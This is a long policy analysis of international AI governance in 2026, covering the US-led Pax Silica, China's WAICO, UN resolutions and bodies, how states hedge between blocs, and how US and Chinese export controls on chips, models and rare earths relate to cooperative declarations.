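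These definitions are broad enough to cover a chip design, the machine that makes the chip and the terminal that ships it, which Helberg told the *Financial Times* might well be in three different countries. The signatories call protecting them "a shared endeavour" and propose five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in major industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade, and the security of AI itself.

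The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding limits on exports to China. The declaration will be a step toward joint export controls if the working groups produce such a list, and otherwise will remain a statement of principles.

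Europe was more hesitant than in June. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported this reluctance three days before the signing. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by 凤凰网, some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. The newspaper still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described an agreement among ten nations.

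### Beijing's reply

Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen a few days after the signing. On 16 November a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the meeting. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. China had also objected to exclusive groups in its 2023 Initiative.

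China's state media were blunter. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

The day after the ministry gave its short answer about the declaration, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke much more harshly about an American export rule. The rule, released in October, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, because of the risk that they will end up in Chinese hands. Guo called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its interests (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026)). The ministry was probably harsher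 about the rule because it affects Chinese companies directly, while the declaration has not yet stopped any shipments. A wish to protect the summit does not explain the difference in tone, because the summit was even closer when Guo spoke.

### A text that China could join

The United States still seeks agreements that include China. On 2 September 2026, under the US chair, the G20's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that they agreed on pro-innovation policy, worker training, intellectual property, standards and investment in the supply chains behind AI. China did not block the statement, although any member could have.

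This is good evidence that the Trump administration objects to what declarations contain more than to negotiating them with rivals. In Paris, it faced another government's draft in its first weeks in office. In the G20, it could use the advantages of a host, and the ministers' list covers subjects close to those in the AI Opportunity statement. The administration treats the UN more coolly. It sent a senior adviser rather than a minister to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Tanner and colleagues report that the American remarks there were about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

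The *Examiner* article presents the G20 statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, though China's endorsement makes it an odd one. Beijing had little to lose by endorsing it because China's own declarations also favour innovation, shared standards and stable supply chains. The two governments can support investment in supply chains for opposite reasons, since Washington hopes to depend less on China and Beijing hopes other countries will keep trading with it.

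### Is Pax Silica an exclusive club?

Elcano's analysis, written soon after the launch, argues that Pax Silica separates allies, who help build AI systems and have priority in a crisis, from clients, who may buy American chips and models on terms Washington sets. Countries that try to keep an equal distance from the United States and China would have to choose a side. The analysis also stresses that the declaration created no new policies. It was mainly a signal, and gave a grand name to existing export controls, mining deals and technology alliances.

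American officials describe Pax Silica in two ways. The State Department calls it "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. The Atlantic Council partly agrees, since the project aims to build an economic order rather than simply telling countries to stop doing business with Beijing. But in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default", and complained that its opponents use dependency as "a leash". A partner might reasonably ask whether it is replacing dependence on those opponents with dependence on the United States.

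Pax Silica's membership has not developed as Elcano expected. Elcano attributed India's absence to the country's lack of frontier capabilities and described the EU as a guest that Washington preferred to keep divided, but India joined in February and the EU in June. The Atlantic Council thought each new member would fill a gap in the supply chain. That fits the Netherlands, with ASML, and Panama, with its canal, but it is less clear which gap El Salvador fills. Kazakhstan joined in June and signed the agreement to establish WAICO three weeks later, and neither side seems to have made it choose between them.

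The San Francisco Declaration fits the idea of a club better, because only ten members signed the stricter text at first. But Washington wanted the Europeans to sign, and they held back because of their own doubts.

Being an ally does not guarantee access to the best technology either. Singapore has signed both Pax Silica declarations, yet the October rule puts it among the countries from which chips are most likely to leak to China. In December 2025, the month Pax Silica began, the United States allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip one generation behind the newest. Elcano sees this as a deliberate policy of selling China older chips to pay for the development of newer ones. For now, access depends more on American licensing decisions than on whether a country has signed.

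### Projects and money

Other critics doubt that Pax Silica is strong enough to exclude anybody. Bean, of the think tank ORF America, lists their complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*: the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean supports the initiative and considers it the best available way to protect American leadership in technology. Bean sees an advantage in combining a general declaration with separate bilateral deals, because Washington can ask each partner for what it does best. But Bean also found "few tangible outcomes" after the June summit.

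The most developed project is Pax Pass, a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. It is meant to verify where cargo comes from and who is handling it, and to share this information with customs and port operators. The State Department will try it in Panama before extending it to other countries. Bean points out that tracking cargo in real time could also help governments enforce export controls, so the system could also let Washington monitor what its partners ship. Another project, the Foundry School, will train workers in partnership with Stanford University.

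The sums are small. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) put American assistance at $50 million. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using money Congress had already provided under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the chip industry. Bean writes of a $50 billion request, but this looks like a slip for $50 million. In December, Bureaucracy Times also reported a proposal for a $250 million fund, and said it was unclear how Washington would finance and monitor its commitments. By comparison, Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion to build chip factories, and Intel still cancelled the project.

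Partners may contribute larger amounts. Bean mentioned proposed investments by SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE, but had seen no clear announcement tied to Pax Silica's aims.

The Atlantic Council identifies gaps that a bigger budget alone would not fill. The members still depend on outsiders for minerals, and agreements to mine ore are not enough if China still refines it. The Council therefore proposes a fund to build refineries in the countries that have the ore. It also wants skilled workers to move more easily between member states, and common standards so that an AI product approved in one market can be sold in another. Such standards are awkward for Washington because they are a form of international governance, even if the members write them together and companies welcome them.

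Bean suggested that Pax Silica could gain credibility by its first anniversary, in December 2026, through specific investments, mineral purchase contracts, construction or a line in the federal budget. In signalling theory, these would be sunk costs, which partners would find more convincing than another declaration. The San Francisco text gave them definitions and working groups instead. Partners also have to judge whether the policy will survive Trump, whose administration abandoned much of Biden's. Bean thinks both American parties want technological leadership, but a country that builds its ports and data centres around Pax Silica also needs the programme itself to last.

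## How do other countries decide what to endorse, and why does the United Nations matter to them?

Pax Silica's partners could not easily replace American technology, so they have to guess how long American policy will last. The United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China for about 15%, and all other countries for the remaining 10%, according to a UN report that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

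A government without its own frontier models has to get AI from somebody else. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which are free to download but still need chips and staff to run. When deciding whether to sign a declaration, such a government is likely to ask what it would gain and whom it might offend.

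### What an endorsement can bring, and what it can cost

Kazakhstan's main interest in the American initiative is access to chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. The same month, the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site that the minister says will run 100,000 advanced chips, with a planned investment of $10 billion. The deal might have happened anyway, but friendly relations with the government that issues the licences probably helped.

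India, which Biden's withdrawn rule had placed in the second tier, also wanted chips. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, points out that Pax Silica offers trusted partners access with no licensing requirement so far. India builds its own models but trains and runs them largely on Nvidia and Google processors. The offer is only a promise to "endeavor", so India has a better argument for access but no right to it.

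Other governments seem to have signed mainly to avoid being left out. Estonia became an observer in June 2026. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said a new era in the global economy had begun and that "as a digital nation, Estonia must keep pace with it" (Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026)). The European Commission expected new opportunities for European business and argued that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Neither announcement mentions a particular shipment or investment.

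An early signature can also bring a place in later talks. When India was absent from the first Pax Silica summit, some Indians worried that their country had missed a chance to shape the semiconductor supply chain. China rewarded Kazakhstan with prestige. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the day after 29 countries founded WAICO, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. He argued in his speech that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

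Signing a declaration is quick, but it may create difficulties for a government later. A small ministry has to send the same few officials to every follow-up meeting. A government that adopts one power's technology may also find it hard to switch, and Bhandari argues that Washington should assure its partners that it will not arbitrarily withdraw what they have adopted. Several Pax Silica signatories are already seeking reassurance about access to American models. Signing may also please Washington but annoy Beijing, or the reverse.

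### Two resolutions in four months

The UN General Assembly makes some of these decisions easier. All 193 members have an equal vote, and no host decides whom to invite. A poor country can help negotiate a text instead of receiving a finished one, and can support it without taking sides. The great powers also have a reason to be generous there, because they need the votes.

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. American diplomats had begun with a few dozen partners and finished with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft resolution on capacity-building, which had more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Both resolutions leave out military AI.

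The American text is mostly about what AI systems should be like. Governments agree that people's rights apply throughout the life of an AI system, and call on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. They also encourage national rules and safeguards, such as ways to identify AI-generated content. The text also covers closing digital divides, a subject many developing countries would have found lacking if the drafters had written only about safety.

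The Chinese text is mostly about who gets access to AI. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and knowledge, and supports cooperation among developing countries. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment. China could cite this phrase against American export controls, although the resolution does not mention them.

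The United States had several reasons to support the Chinese resolution. China had accepted the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and references to human rights, which are missing from all four texts that China alone has addressed to other countries. The American mission said afterwards that its diplomats had worked to bring the Chinese text into line with the March resolution. Opposing the Chinese resolution would also have meant opposing help for poor countries, in front of those countries, over a phrase that could not force Washington to grant any licences.

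China had similar reasons to support the American text. It could hardly argue that the UN should lead on AI and then oppose the Assembly's first resolution on it. The passages on development suited China, and the human rights language restricted it no more than the language it had accepted at Bletchley. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, described the two resolutions as complementary and the American one as more general.

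Neither government revealed much about its sincerity, because both texts were easy to support, but they did show that they could accept each other's vocabulary. Developing countries gained more, because the two powers were competing for co-sponsors and both promised in their resolutions to pay attention to those countries' needs. The Chinese text had more co-sponsors, which suggests that capacity-building is especially popular, but the gap is modest.

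### A panel for evidence and a dialogue for governments

Later in 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating two AI bodies. They set up both in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society.

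The panel is useful to governments that cannot afford an AI institute. Its preliminary report, published just before the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find it is too late to act. It also attributed the gap between countries to unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility but leaves governments to work out their own policies.

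The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its four themes included bridging the AI divide and making AI safe, secure and trustworthy, the main subjects of the Chinese and American resolutions respectively. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. Less than two weeks earlier, El Salvador had joined the American-led Pax Silica and Estonia had become an observer, so neither country treated the UN as an alternative to that group.

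Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

People choose whether to respond to a written consultation, so the results may not be representative, but the difference between the groups makes sense. Most UN members are developing countries, and the UN is more likely to help them train engineers than to restrain a company in California or Hangzhou. A government also needs capacity before it can do much about safety, including people who can test the models its hospitals buy. But capacity also has political appeal, because computing centres and training courses are easier to show to voters than a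 disaster that was prevented. The ranking suggests that India was not imposing its own preference when it put access first in the New Delhi declaration, and many of the governments that signed probably agreed.

Chatham House thinks the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or WAICO. It sees more promise in helping other countries make their rules compatible. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on basic terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages, none of which requires the United States and China to trust each other. A developer in a poorer country could then show once that its product was safe, rather than paying for a new certificate in every market.

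Chatham House also recommends coalitions in which countries pool computing power and expertise so that they depend less on the AI superpowers. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Such projects could reduce dependence in some areas, but nobody has shown that they can produce a frontier model.

Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were fairly positive about Geneva. More than one called it the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract. The Dialogue may have little time to improve, since its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. The UN will soon have a new Secretary-General, who cannot abolish the Dialogue alone because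 the General Assembly created it, but could let it fade.

### Joining both sides

A government can join UN, Chinese and US initiatives at the same time. Joining the initiatives of rival powers to avoid depending on either is called hedging. The table shows which initiatives eight states have joined. WAICO membership comes from Chinese announcements, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The San Francisco signatories come from Combs. The last column gives one AI summit declaration endorsed by each state, though some have endorsed several.

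| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | A summit declaration it endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Paris |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | New Delhi (host) |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | Paris |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | New Delhi |
| Costa Rica | Yes | No | No | New Delhi |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes | Paris |
| Indonesia | No | No | Yes | Paris |
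| Iran | No | No | Yes | New Delhi |

Only Kazakhstan is in both Pax Silica and WAICO. It has long followed what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy, which means keeping useful relations with several powers without aligning with any one of them. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on models that Meta published, Google has agreed to run a cloud centre in Astana, and Chinese companies supply other parts of its technology. Leaving either camp would therefore disrupt projects already under way.

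In August 2026 Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington planned to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined a rival one. The plan was in an undated draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and the State Department had not publicly adopted it. In September Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* wrote that Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose, but in late October RUSI still counted it in both coalitions.

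Kazakhstan can resist some of this pressure because it has materials that other countries want. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year, second only to Canada. A company there also plans to produce gallium, a metal whose export China has restricted. If the United States expelled Kazakhstan, it would weaken a project meant to secure these materials, but if it does nothing, other partners may conclude that they can join WAICO too. That may be why the warning reached the press as a draft, although officials could also have leaked it to see how partners would react.

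Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most Pax Silica members, including the EU and Costa Rica. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it has been punished. The evidence would be stronger if the other members signed later and Kazakhstan did not.

India hedges without belonging to WAICO. It signed Pax Silica on the last day of its own summit, where it had just won support from some 90 governments, including China's, for a declaration about sharing AI. This let it speak for developing countries and move closer to the United States in the same week. Bhandari expects India to keep guarding against "any crippling dependence on the United States". He thinks that if India bars Chinese suppliers from its AI industry, it will be for its own reasons, as when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks. Indian companies may keep buying cheap Chinese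 hardware, whatever their government has signed.

Hedging works best for countries with a large market, rare minerals or a useful location. A small state with none of these can sign many texts, but neither power has much reason to compete for its support. Such states can gain more by acting through a regional group or the UN, where they can combine their votes.

### Is there a third path?

Regional groups have written a good deal about AI. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) used these texts to dispute the common picture of a race between the United States and China, with Europe competing as a regulator. They argue that most of the world is refusing to choose sides and is building governance systems around its own problems.

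The researchers collected 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. They used a large language model for the first round of coding, to mark which themes each document covered. They then checked quotations by hand, developed the themes and mapped which ones the four groups shared, leaving out any theme that a group had mentioned fewer than eight times.

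All four groups shared ten priorities, including the digital economy, education and skills, work, gender equality, climate policy and international cooperation. Risk was less prominent, ranking among the fifteen most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20 but not for ASEAN or APEC. This fits the UN consultation, in which governments put capacity-building ahead of safety.

The study's central idea is "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same goal. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN wants safeguards before companies deploy a system, the African Union wants to close the underlying social gaps, and the G20 asks for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues conclude that countries should check whether a partner's rules protect people well enough instead of insisting on identical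 laws. This is a sensible approach to negotiation, but the documents show only what the groups intend to do about bias. Showing that the four methods work equally well would require evidence from actual AI systems.

The groups disagree about data. The African Union and ASEAN stress national control, partly to stop foreign companies from extracting data and selling back products made from it, while APEC and the G20 stress the free flow of data across borders. Turobov and colleagues think this division matters more than the abstract debate about open and closed AI.

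ASEAN is their best example of hedging, which they call multi-alignment. In 2024 it agreed to "collaborate" with the United States on compatible approaches to governance, and supported joint work with India on skills and infrastructure. But it only "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative, much as governments later did with India's follow-up projects in New Delhi. The African Union has less leverage. It sets ambitions beyond its present means and uses them to ask partners such as the EU and UNESCO for training and advice.

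There is good evidence that these groups have their own interests, but weaker evidence that they have escaped the US-China rivalry. Turobov and colleagues describe the "global majority" as representing 62% of the world's GDP, but that is APEC's share, which includes the United States and China. Both countries also belong to the G20. Countries can easily share broad themes such as digital transformation, and official texts do not show who supplies a country's chips. The documents they studied also end in 2024, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed. ASEAN can avoid choosing as a group, but its members have since made different choices. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement.

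### Texts that developing countries write themselves

The study also records complaints about how declarations are made. A 2024 ASEAN speech noted that only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in the major AI governance initiatives, and that 118, mostly in the Global South, were missing. The African Union pointed out that most meetings are held in cities in rich countries, which are expensive to travel to.

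India's summit let many more countries endorse a declaration, but not all of them helped draft it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after India had published it, so they could only accept the text as it stood. Similarly, those that joined Pax Silica in 2026 endorsed a declaration from December 2025. A government may be content with a text it did not write, especially one that commits it to little, but its signature is then poor evidence of what it would have asked for.

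The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is better evidence. African governments adopted it in Kigali in April 2025, and 49 countries endorsed it. They wanted African datasets, affordable computing power, more trained people and a continental AI council. They also proposed a $60 billion fund, financed by governments, companies and philanthropists, because they thought the need was that large. The signatories still had to find the donors for this fund, which would be many times larger than anything China has offered through WAICO or the United States through Pax Silica.

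The BRICS group of large emerging economies issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders said the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI and benefit from it. They supported open-source cooperation and fair competition, and wanted protection for people whose work AI companies use for training. Much of the statement resembles China's own texts, and China and Russia are both members, so it does not reflect only the views of poorer countries. But Brazil held the group's presidency and chaired the negotiations, and it had pursued several of the same aims at the G20 the year before.

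India and the United Arab Emirates both supported the BRICS statement, which treats access to AI as a matter of fairness among all countries. Within eight months, both had also joined Pax Silica, whose text reserves the best access for trusted partners. A government that has to buy its AI abroad can easily reconcile the two, because it asks for access as a right where it has the votes and bargains for it elsewhere.

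## Can a state call for cooperation and restrict exports at the same time?

Countries have to bargain for access to AI partly because the United States and China both restrict exports. Over the same years, both have called for international cooperation on AI, sometimes within days of announcing a new restriction. A government can do both at once, but whether the restrictions undo the cooperation depends on what it withholds, from whom, and how suddenly.

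### American controls on chips

The current American rules began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), started requiring licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS defined advanced chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated about as fast as the company's best chip, but exchanged data slowly enough to need no licence.

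BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. The new rules kept the strict requirements for China and extended licensing to more countries and products, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. They also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches and subsidiaries. In December 2024 BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment again, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

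The Framework for AI Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, went furthest. It sorted countries into tiers for chips and was the first American rule to control model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run a copy. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but exempted those whose developers had published the weights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department objected to "burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

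Policy on sales to China went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of stock. The administration let sales resume that summer and approved the more powerful H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new approach into the regulations in January. Officials had previously refused a licence unless there was a special reason to grant it, a policy known as a presumption of denial. They now judge applications for certain chips case by case. The rule limits a company's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States, and it requires the buyer to screen people who use the chips remotely.

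The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also covers remote use. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still rent time on one in another country's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

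The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore avoid a requirement that its Singaporean competitor has to meet. BIS also repealed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights, a year and a half after it stopped enforcing the framework.

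### When using a model counts as an export

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to AI models more severely than Biden's framework would have done. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a directive that required a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody.

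An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the complaint to be about Fable 5 and replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

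The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. The directive treated remote use of a model as an export. It relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners.

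On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover allied governments, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the directive on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

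### China's controls and the truce

China restricts exports of materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. On 9 October 2025 it announced controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China also claimed control, for the first time, over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar control over foreign-made chips.

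China acted nine days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. In November 2026, both extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027.

| Measure | Government | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, from October 2022 | United States | In force |
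| Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, January 2026 | United States | In force |
| Rule on remote access and five more countries, November 2026 | United States | In force |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Control on model weights, January 2025 | United States | Repealed in November 2026 |
| Directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | United States | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
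| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, December 2024 | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

### Controls and declarations by date

Several of these measures came close to an AI declaration.

| Period | Export controls | Declarations and summits |
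|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | US widens its chip rules (17 October) | China's Global AI Governance Initiative (18 October); Bletchley Declaration (1 November) |
| July 2025 | US lets Nvidia resume H20 sales to China | America's AI Action Plan (23 July); China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (26 July) |
| Autumn 2025 | US Affiliates Rule (30 September); China's rare-earth controls (9 October) | Xi promotes WAICO at the APEC summit |
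| June 2026 | US directive to Anthropic (12 June); exemption for trusted partners (26 June) | G7 summit (15 to 17 June); Pax Silica summit (25 and 26 June) |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access (in force 19 November) | San Francisco Declaration (15 November); Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen the same week |

China's Initiative came out a day after the American rules, probably by coincidence. Xi presented the text at a forum that China had planned long in advance, and officials could hardly have drafted, approved and translated it overnight. BIS was updating a rule from a year earlier. The Initiative's criticism of coercive measures does, however, fit the controls already in force. Washington also knew the date of the Bletchley summit but issued the rules two weeks beforehand, even though they might annoy China, another guest. China still attended and endorsed the declaration.

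The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 followed separate timetables. Trump had ordered his officials in January to write a plan within 180 days, while China released its plan at an annual conference. But their contents clash. The American plan aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls, while China's calls for fewer technology barriers.

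The clearest connection in autumn 2025 is between the two governments' export controls, which they later suspended together. Xi may have hoped that promoting WAICO would reassure countries worried about rare earths, but he already wanted the organisation before the dispute began.

The June 2026 directive also seems to have had its own cause, the reported jailbreak. It is less clear why the exemption came on the second day of the Pax Silica summit. It left out the guests' governments, so it seems poorly suited to reassuring the guests, if that was Lutnick's aim. Complaints from the guests may have helped end the directive four days later, but nobody has published evidence of this.

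There are more reasons to suspect a link in November. BIS announced the rule on remote access on the same day that ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinate policy at a higher level, had directed and written the rule. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) links the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Congress had also been pressing for action, and Washington may have wanted a stronger position before the meeting in Shenzhen. All of these explanations could be true, so the date alone cannot show which mattered most.

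### How each side uses declarations in the dispute

China first tried a binding procedure, starting a World Trade Organization case against the American chip rules in December 2022. The United States answered that trade judges should not decide questions of national security. Declarations gave China another way to make its case to other governments. Its 2023 Initiative opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The word "unilateral" matters because China accepts UN sanctions, which it can veto in the Security Council. China can also cite the later UN resolution on capacity-building, in which the United States accepted a phrase about a "non-discriminatory" business environment.

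China's rare-earth controls are hard to reconcile with the same clause. They were unilateral, they could have disrupted AI supply chains, and China has a near-monopoly on refining. Chinese officials defend their controls much as American officials do, as ordinary licensing of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. When China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities, it said that exporters could apply to supply them and would get licences if they met the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

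The United States justifies its export restrictions mainly in the rules themselves. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was restricting China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau promises to promote American technology abroad for legitimate business while ensuring that others do not exploit it "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

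American politicians often add an economic reason. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". This supports China's claim that the controls are meant to hold back a competitor. The San Francisco Declaration helps Washington respond, because ten governments agreed there that losing technology to a hostile state can be a security problem even if the damage is economic.

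### Do controls contradict calls for cooperation?

Most declarations do not promise access to chips. At Bletchley, governments agreed to study risks together, and requiring a licence to export Nvidia processors does not prevent that. The claim that export controls contradict these declarations is therefore weak if it rests only on their friendly tone.

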